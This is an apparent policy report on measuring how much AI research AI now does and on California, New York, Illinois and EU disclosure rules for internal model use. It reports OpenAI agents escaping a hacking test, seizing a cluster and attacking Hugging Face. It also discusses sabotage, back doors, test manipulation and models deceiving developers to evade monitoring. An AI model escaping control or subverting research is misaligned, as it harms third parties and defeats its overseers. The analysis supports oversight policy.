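The examiners' main weakness is that they cover only some firms. Banks, insurers and utilities have had regulators for generations because they need permission to operate. Most employers and landlords don't need permission, so no examiner visits them regularly to ask how they choose applicants or tenants. AI companies that automate their own research also have no long-established regulator of this kind.

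The public also has to take supervision on trust, because bank examiners' findings are confidential by law and a bank generally can't publish them. If an examiner makes a bank fix a model that was unfairly refusing older borrowers, those borrowers benefit without knowing it, and the public can't tell that case from one in which no examiner looked at the model. Regulators could publish more without naming firms, as the Bank of England and the FCA do when they publish their survey results by sector. State insurance regulators could use answers to the first part of their questionnaire to publish the share of health insurers that use AI to handle claims.

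A public register lets many more people spot a problem. Workers may notice that a familiar product isn't listed, and a researcher can compare what a vendor registers with what it advertises. But they need an official to investigate what they find.

Under the EU's 2026 amendments, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents about AI systems through market surveillance authorities, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating a lender could therefore get documents that no applicant would see. But it would first need a reason to think that the lender used a model, and it would find that reason in the database only if the lender had built the model itself.

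## How could outsiders tell how much AI research is done by AI?

It is hard to measure how much AI research is done by AI, because when a company uses its current model to help build the next one, people and AI may both contribute to the same code, experiments and decisions. By contrast, an examiner who wants to know what a bank's scoring model does can count the applicants it turned down.

Researchers have proposed ways to measure AI's contribution to AI research, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their own figures. The figures show that AI now does a large part of the hands-on work, but they are much weaker evidence of how far AI has sped up research, which matters more for early warning.

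### From idea to result

Suppose a researcher comes up with the idea that a model would write better software if it trained on more bug reports. The researcher has to decide whether this idea deserves computing time more than dozens of others do. Someone then designs the experiment, choosing how many bug reports to add, what to compare the new model with, and what would count as an improvement. Someone also writes the code, starts the training run and watches for crashes. Finally, someone works out whether the model really improved and what to try next.

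AI can automate each step to varying degrees. For ideas, it proposes and ranks experiments. For design, it turns a hunch into a specific test, and for coding, it writes and debugs the software for that test. When running experiments, it spreads the work across many machines and handles failures. For analysis, it looks for patterns in the results and judges whether they are real.

AI companies usually divide AI research between research scientists, who choose and interpret experiments, and research engineers, who build and run them, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AI has been most useful for the engineers' tasks. At the workshop, one employee of a frontier developer described using AI to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future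 models, far more than one person could have made.

AI has since taken on more of the scientists' work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a project in which AI agents tried to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

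### Fourteen things to measure

The most complete list of possible measures comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Their fourteen metrics fit roughly into four groups:

| Group | What to measure | Can outsiders estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; the fall in compute needed to reach a given score | Yes, for released models |
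| Actual use | How researchers spend their time; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; staff's views on how much AI helps | Hardly at all |
| Oversight | Whether monitoring catches staged sabotage; misbehaviour in tests; defects in AI's work; real attempts at subversion; what AI may do without approval | Mostly not, except for tests of released models |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; division of compute; compute's share of research spending | Roughly, from public sources |

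Capability tests measure what AI could do if a company let it. They can give early warning, because a model has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. Companies readily publish good scores. For example, Anthropic cites METR's measurements of the longest software tasks its models can complete about half the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a person. That length grew from four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later.

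Test tasks are more clearly defined than real research, which may have a vague goal and take months to produce results. A test can also exaggerate progress. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns against treating this as a real-world gain, because the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

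Tests of research judgement are harder to design. Anthropic found 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments when the person's next step had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore useful for comparing one model with the next, but it doesn't show that models have better judgement than researchers.

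### Time and decisions

How researchers spend their time is a more direct measure of how much research AI does. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies the activity on each researcher's screen. The company would report the share of time spent coding, designing experiments, reading papers, directing AI and checking its output. If researchers moved from writing code to reviewing AI's code, that would be strong evidence of automation.

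The software would miss any thinking done away from a computer, and it wouldn't show whether an hour of checking was careful. Staff could also divide their time differently simply because the company changed its priorities. Outsiders can't estimate this metric without the company's help, and staff may object to having their screens watched.

Another metric tracks AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, how to divide compute among teams and whether to release a model. Managers would fill in a short survey when they sign off on a decision, noting, for example, whether AI supplied the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted with little change.

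The survey has the same problem as New York City's hiring law, because somebody inside the organisation has to judge how much weight the AI's output carried. Managers may also play down AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. Outsiders have almost no way to estimate the metric, and companies would be reluctant to publish it because it reveals their strategy.

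### Where the computing power and money go

A company divides its computing power among training, experiments, its own AI agents, its customers and other uses. If the agents' share grows faster than the customers', the company is probably automating more of its own work. But this measure can mislead, because agents that become more efficient might do more research with a smaller share of the computing power.

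Developers already track compute closely because it costs so much. Outsiders can estimate roughly how it is divided from spending, but not in enough detail to see what the agents are doing. In 2024, many frontier developers stopped disclosing even the compute used for the main stage of training. Anthropic has since measured how it allocates its own compute, but only for the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. One week could easily include or miss a big training run.

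Capital share is simpler to calculate:

*capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100*

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $4 billion on salaries and everything else, so its capital share is 60%. If AI replaces researchers and the company moves $1.5 billion from salaries to compute, the share rises to 75%. It would also rise to 75% if the company kept all its researchers and spent another $6 billion on a larger training run. An outsider who saw only the percentage couldn't tell these cases apart, although knowing the number of researchers would help.

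Companies could produce this figure from their existing accounts. Outsiders would find it harder because they would have to separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. Individual researchers' bills can give a hint. Top OpenAI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

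### Attempts to subvert research

The oversight metrics measure whether people still control the research. The most striking is the number of AI subversion incidents, which are real cases of an AI system trying to undermine the company's work, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a back door in code or manipulating a test result. For each incident, the company would record what happened, how it was detected, how serious it was and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

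According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Outsiders learned something about this case because it affected other organisations. They may see no sign of an incident that stays inside the company.

The company may not see every incident either. Sabotage that a system hides well is not counted, and better monitoring can raise the count while behaviour stays the same. The count also depends on how an incident is defined, since a model that deletes the wrong file may have been careless with an ambiguous instruction.

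Anthropic has reported that its agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that a monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of them, or more than 20,000. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review roughly 50, or one in 2,000, according to IT之家. These numbers don't measure subversion, because a blocked action may be an ordinary error.

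Most of the fourteen metrics depend on the company's own records. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and they want independent organisations to check the results or collect the data themselves. They also want governments to receive some of the most sensitive metrics in confidence.

### What the companies have published

The best-known figures look as if they answer the same question, but they don't:

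| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Lines merged into production code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | Over 90%, September 2026 | Claude's share of code contributions |
| Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 | Research and development work that Claude led |
| Google DeepMind | About 88%, October 2026 | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to |
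| OpenAI | 3.1, September 2026 | Eight-hour days of agent running time per human workday |
| OpenAI | 46%, November 2026 | Two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished unaided |

The 90% figure comes from Anthropic's October securities filing, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Part of the apparent rise from 80% in May could come from a change in what the company counts. When Anthropic published the 80% figure, its leaders were already saying that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code. Anthropic explained that the leaders' estimate included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covered only production code and missed some of Claude's work because of gaps in tracking.

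Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that people were still involved in 88% of changes at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic, AI wrote 90% of the code. One company could truthfully report both figures if people steer most of the changes that AI writes. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to fix a slow program, reject its first attempt, suggest a different approach and accept the second attempt. The agent would have written all the code, but a person would have steered the change. DeepMind also said that AI wrote most of its production code.

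Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, which includes more than code. The company released the figure in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Campbell (2026) reported it that month in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and people only supervise.

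To apply the scale, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but it did none of it fully autonomously.

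This is probably the most informative figure that any developer has published, because it covers the whole research process and comes with a definition. Its weakness is that Anthropic's own model is both the investigator and the judge. The result could also depend on how the company divides the work into categories. If it splits coding into fifty categories and choosing research directions into two, coding will dominate the average unless the company gives the other two more weight. These problems are less likely to explain the large rise since February, provided that Anthropic used the same method both times.

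*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's figure measures how long agents run, not what they achieve. An agent that spends twelve hours overnight on a useless fix adds one and a half workdays. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post the figure comes from, cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as such measures. It also says that OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

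OpenAI published a follow-up post in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers how researchers spend their time, how agent use compares with labour costs, and how many experiments researchers run. These measures are close to several of the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March, so at least some of those metrics are practical to collect. Agents' success rates varied between tasks in a way that a single average would have hidden. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks concerned with running models efficiently.

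### Why most of the code isn't most of the work

Suppose coding takes up half the time in a research project, and AI makes coding ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 55, because the 50 days of coding shrink to 5. Research has become about 1.8 times faster (100 ÷ 55), even though AI may write every line of code.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 55 days. Speeding up coding further doesn't help much, because the other work still takes 50 days, so research could never go more than twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that hasn't sped up limits the whole. If AI also doubled the speed of the other work, the project would take 30 days and research would be 3.3 times faster. The share of code that AI writes would be the same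 whether or not the other work sped up.

The same arithmetic helps explain another of Anthropic's figures. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. By the third quarter, according to Infobae, the figure was more than 45 times. The researcher in the example finishes 1.8 times as many projects and so writes 1.8 times as much code, if each project needs as much code as before. On that assumption, code output could rise eightfold only if coding had once taken up at least 87.5% of the work, and 45-fold only if it had taken up at least about 98%.

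So a lot of the extra code must have gone into longer programs or extra work. Some of the extra work is valuable. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so the fixes improved Anthropic's service without necessarily speeding up work on its next model. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

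Anthropic's own estimate of the overall effect is much lower. The company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The 1.8 in the example is consistent with that estimate, but so are many other assumptions.

The code figures still have some value. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden inspiration, and that most progress comes from trying something at a larger scale, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, the work being automated was already a large part of research. Bottlenecks can also move, because a company that notices its engineers waiting for code review has a strong reason to automate code review next.

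### Asking the staff

Researchers know how their own work has changed, so a company could ask them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The company thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered how the question could bias their answers.

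People are bad at estimating how much AI contributes to their work. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly decided whether experienced software developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic's staff today. The error in the developers' estimates is more relevant, because they had just done the work and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

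Part of the problem is that respondents have to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI. They may remember the afternoon when an agent did three days' work and forget the hours they spent correcting its mistakes. Respondents may also underestimate AI's help. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may come to take it for granted, or leave out tasks they have handed over so completely that they no longer think of them as part of the job.

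METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised similar objections to an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

Even accurate survey answers wouldn't show how fast the company as a whole is progressing. A researcher could produce four times as much and still have to wait for computing time or a colleague's decision. Surveys are better for finding out where AI helps than for measuring how much. They could show, for instance, whether AI helps safety teams less than the teams that make models more capable, as long as both groups misjudge the gain to a similar degree.

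### Are the models improving faster?

If AI is speeding up research, models should eventually improve faster. Outsiders can check this by plotting the test scores of released models over time. In its 2026 report, IFP found limited and conflicting evidence. Anthropic's own tests suggested that improvement had sped up with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR, which has had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

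In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to extra compute and investment in its organisation. In November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

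Both statements could be true, because improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. AI could then be contributing a great deal while only keeping progress at its usual pace. Sources also define recursive self-improvement differently. The News International describes it as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug new models. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that can design and build its successor entirely on its own, and says it hasn't reached that point.

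The setting may also have mattered. As with layoffs in New York, a company may overstate AI's role to investors and understate it to officials, and an outsider who doesn't know which motive is stronger can't correct for the bias.

A steeper trend in public test scores wouldn't prove that AI caused it, either, because a company that doubles its compute may get better models with no help from AI agents. The scores also arrive late. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, its research could speed up for months before the public trend changes.

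### Would better figures settle the argument?

The CSET workshop in July 2025 brought together people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. They agreed that a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed widely about how likely it was.

Toner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to four pictures of how research works. In the first, AI takes over a growing share of the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and the remaining obstacles are soon overcome. In the second, automation spreads just as far, but each round of effort yields too little to keep the process going, and progress levels off. In the third, which follows Amdahl's law, the tasks that AI can't do limit how fast research can go. In the fourth, people keep discovering that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't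 yet do, so people remain essential even if research moves very fast.

The workshop found that new data might not show which view is right, because people on each side can explain away evidence against them. At the time, for example, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that would soon improve. Similarly, a rising share of automated tasks might mean that full automation is near, or only that companies are first automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

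Participants still wanted much better data. The indicators they considered most valuable and practical included the length of tasks that AI can complete, direct measures of progress in training methods, and researchers' impressions of what still needs a person. Some other evidence would bear more directly on the dispute. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work, that supports the view that people remain essential. If AI needs less and less data to learn an unfamiliar task, its skill at AI research is more likely to spread quickly to other fields.

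Any single index of automation can also understate progress near the top of its range, where a small rise can mean a large gain in speed. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes twice as fast when AI's share is 50%, 10 times as fast at 90%, and 100 times as fast at 99%. The rise from 90% to 99% would look modest on a chart, even though it speeds up research far more than the rise from zero to 50%. Limits on compute would keep the real speedups smaller, but a regulator who waited for a large change in the index could still act too late.

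Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI progresses from engineering to running experiments, then to generating ideas and finally to setting research strategy. If each step takes less time than the one before, that would be some warning that AI will soon reach the last. As of January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for generating ideas or setting strategy. Anthropic's test of next steps is an early attempt at such a benchmark, and it relies on records of research sessions that only the company has.

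## What must AI developers tell governments about models they use internally?

California's and New York's laws require a large AI developer to tell the state how it assesses the risk of a catastrophe from its own use of its models, and to report certain incidents. As IFP points out, neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, so AI companies chose to publish their figures on how much of their research AI does.

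California's law is the only one of its kind fully in force in the US. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois passed a third in July 2026. The EU's AI Act probably covers much internal use too, but its wording is open to dispute. California's law had an early test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's servers. According to a state official, the law didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in.

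### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. The law's requirements do not cover models trained with less compute, even at a covered company. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

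The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Faster AI research does not in itself count as a catastrophic risk, however fast it becomes.

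A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the people or software overseeing it. The framework must also explain how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

The state doesn't set standards for any of this. Each developer decides what to promise, and the law requires it to keep those promises. A cautious developer that makes detailed commitments therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. But a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens its commitments.

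Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they "deploy" it, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. They don't have to publish one for a model that only their own staff use. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment either. A company could perhaps use that exception for early customers like those who tried Mythos Preview before its announcement, depending on what it had asked them to do.

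The main duty for internal use is that developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from that use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing. The law doesn't specify how long a summary should be or what evidence it should contain. A developer also has to summarize only the assessments it has carried out, and how often it carries them out depends largely on its own framework.

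Even quarterly summaries can miss a model's whole period of secret use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and a quarter lasts about 91 days. If a summary were equally likely to be due on any day, the chance of one being due in that period would be 42 ÷ 91, or about 46%. Unless the company reported early, the state would more likely than not have learned of the model from the announcement.

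### Which incidents count

All frontier developers, including the smaller ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
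- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The report has to state whether the incident involved internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Deception is the only incident that counts without actual harm, and it doesn't count in tests designed to provoke it. That exception makes sense, because researchers often set up situations that tempt a model to deceive them, and Cal OES would learn little from a report each time a model did. But the definition leaves out many near misses. If a model escaped its developer's control, copied itself to an outside server and ran there for a week, the developer might owe no report as long as nobody was hurt or deceived.

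An earlier version of the bill was broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from the month the bill passed, lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They narrowed the definitions of some incidents to cover only those that cause actual harm. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The earlier version would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, but the final law requires only the confidential summaries.

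### What is known about the first filings

The public knows almost nothing about what developers have filed. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers submit their summaries and anyone can report an incident, but it doesn't give the number of submissions. The first annual report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* page lists no earlier report.

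That annual report won't cover the summaries, because SB 53 requires it to contain only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. The law also lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

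The legislature kept these documents secret on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a weakness in a company's monitoring, but a poor one to withhold the number of companies that have filed. Without that number, the public can't tell a developer that files every quarter from one that has never filed. If the January report lists no incidents, the public also won't know whether none occurred or companies failed to report them.

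Unlike the public, Cal OES knows which developers have filed, but it has no official list of those that should, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to register. This probably matters little for famous companies, but it could matter for a lesser-known one that trains a large model without announcing it.

The law allows developers to redact information in published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

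Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of the year's total. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to report an incident. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

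### How New York and Illinois went further

California's choices matter beyond the state, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act into line with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had signed the original act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity".

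The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds, definitions of risk and list of incidents almost word for word. Its biggest addition is a register of large frontier developers, which may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and people officials can contact. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, and the office will publish a list of developers that have filed.

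The list will show which companies accept that the law covers them, but not which models they use. Kwon and Casper also point out that the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model used only by staff in San Francisco and run on computers in Texas might fall outside it.

New York's regulator will have more freedom than California's. Companies will need its approval to submit summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, and it can share the summaries with other government bodies. It can also consider new reporting requirements if they would improve safety and transparency. It might use this power to ask how much of a company's research is done by AI.

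Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws compare as follows:

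| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts | In force | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
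| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The deadlines also start at different points. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a developer in those states can't postpone its report by continuing to investigate.

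### Does EU law cover internal use?

The American laws mention internal use explicitly, while the EU's AI Act does not. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, makes the most detailed case that the act covers internal use anyway. Apollo says it is still an open question whether the act does.

The argument starts with the act's wording on systems that a provider puts into service "for own use". A developer that gives its staff in Dublin an unreleased coding agent has arguably put that agent into service in the EU. Apollo also finds other ways the act could apply. For example, the act covers systems whose output people use in the EU, so it might apply if the agent ran in California and only its code reached Dublin.

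However, the act treats models and systems separately. A system is a model plus the tools and software that let people use it. The duties on general-purpose models apply when a company places a model "on the market", and the act doesn't mention putting a model into service.

Apollo addresses this gap by citing recital 97 of the act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An AI model needs software and access to files to do much research, so most internal models would qualify. The recital makes an exception for some purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk, the act's term for the most powerful ones, should always be subject to their obligations. This supports Apollo's reading, although a recital guides how courts interpret a law and doesn't create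 duties by itself.

The act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

An AI company might argue that all its internal models fall under the EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research. Apollo thinks this exemption is narrow, because the act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at a product. Apollo borrows a test from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions at laboratory scale. On this reading, a model that a company trains to misbehave so that researchers can study why would be exempt, but a model that writes code for the company's next commercial product would not.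 Apollo concedes that the European Commission could interpret the exemption more broadly.

If the act does apply, its requirements are stricter than California's. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that the safety duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the EU's code of practice, which spells out how to comply. Meta hasn't signed, so it must show compliance another way.

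Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. They must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The reports must explain the root cause, which SB 53 doesn't require.

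On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

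### Unclear scope, one-time checks and unequal information

Apollo examines whether EU law applies to internal use. Kwon and Casper largely accept its reading but argue that regulators in the EU and the US would still learn too little. They identify three gaps: unclear scope, checks designed for products that don't change, and regulators' dependence on what companies choose to tell them.

The paper's main American example of unclear scope is the undefined word "extensively" in SB 53. The ambiguity has a limited effect because the word applies only to one item in the published framework. The duty to send summaries covers any assessment of internal use, extensive or not. A developer that wanted to tell the state less would do better to carry out fewer assessments than to argue about what "extensively" means.

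A more serious problem is that the checks are fixed while the models change. An internal model can change constantly, because no customers depend on it staying the same. Developers in California and New York decide for themselves which changes are big enough to require a new disclosure. Suppose a developer counts a change as substantial only if it improves performance by at least 5%, and it releases a 2% improvement to its staff every week. After 13 weeks the model is 29% better, and the developer has not had to report any of the changes.

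The EU's code of practice requires new evaluations when a model gets more computing power or access to more tools, not just on fixed dates. But a developer has to update its safety case only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined the case. The developer makes that judgement, so it could treat each weekly change as minor.

The information gap is the hardest to close. American regulators receive summaries without the underlying test results or records, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets up a way to verify the summaries. Suppose a developer's full assessment found that its monitoring caught 60% of staged sabotage attempts. The developer might write in its summary that monitoring "substantially reduces" the risk, which is true, but an official would learn very little from it. The Illinois audits, which lawmakers approved after Kwon and Casper wrote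 their paper, should help.

According to Kwon and Casper, EU regulators receive a detailed report on a model only when its developer places it on the market. For a purely internal model, they would see mainly the company's general safety policy and any incident reports. But this is hard to reconcile with recital 97, which Kwon and Casper also rely on. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the developer should owe the detailed report as well. The Commission could close much of this gap by confirming that the report is required.

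### The OpenAI attack

OpenAI's agents escaped in July during a test of how well they could hack. One of their targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack.

The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in days before OpenAI realised its own test was responsible. The public then learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

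At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under California's SB 53, Mission Local reported. IFP concluded that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack.

Most of the definition clearly didn't fit, because there were no reports of deaths, injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The category for deception is less clear-cut. The agents had defeated OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, since this test was designed to measure hacking. But the state would also have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, both of which a bolder regulator might have argued.

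A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped much. Both California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours depend on what the developer knows, and for several days OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible. The victim knew more than OpenAI during that time, and Cal OES's portal accepts incident reports from the public, but a company under attack has little reason to suspect that the attack comes from an AI developer's test.

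In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

### Anthropic's October report

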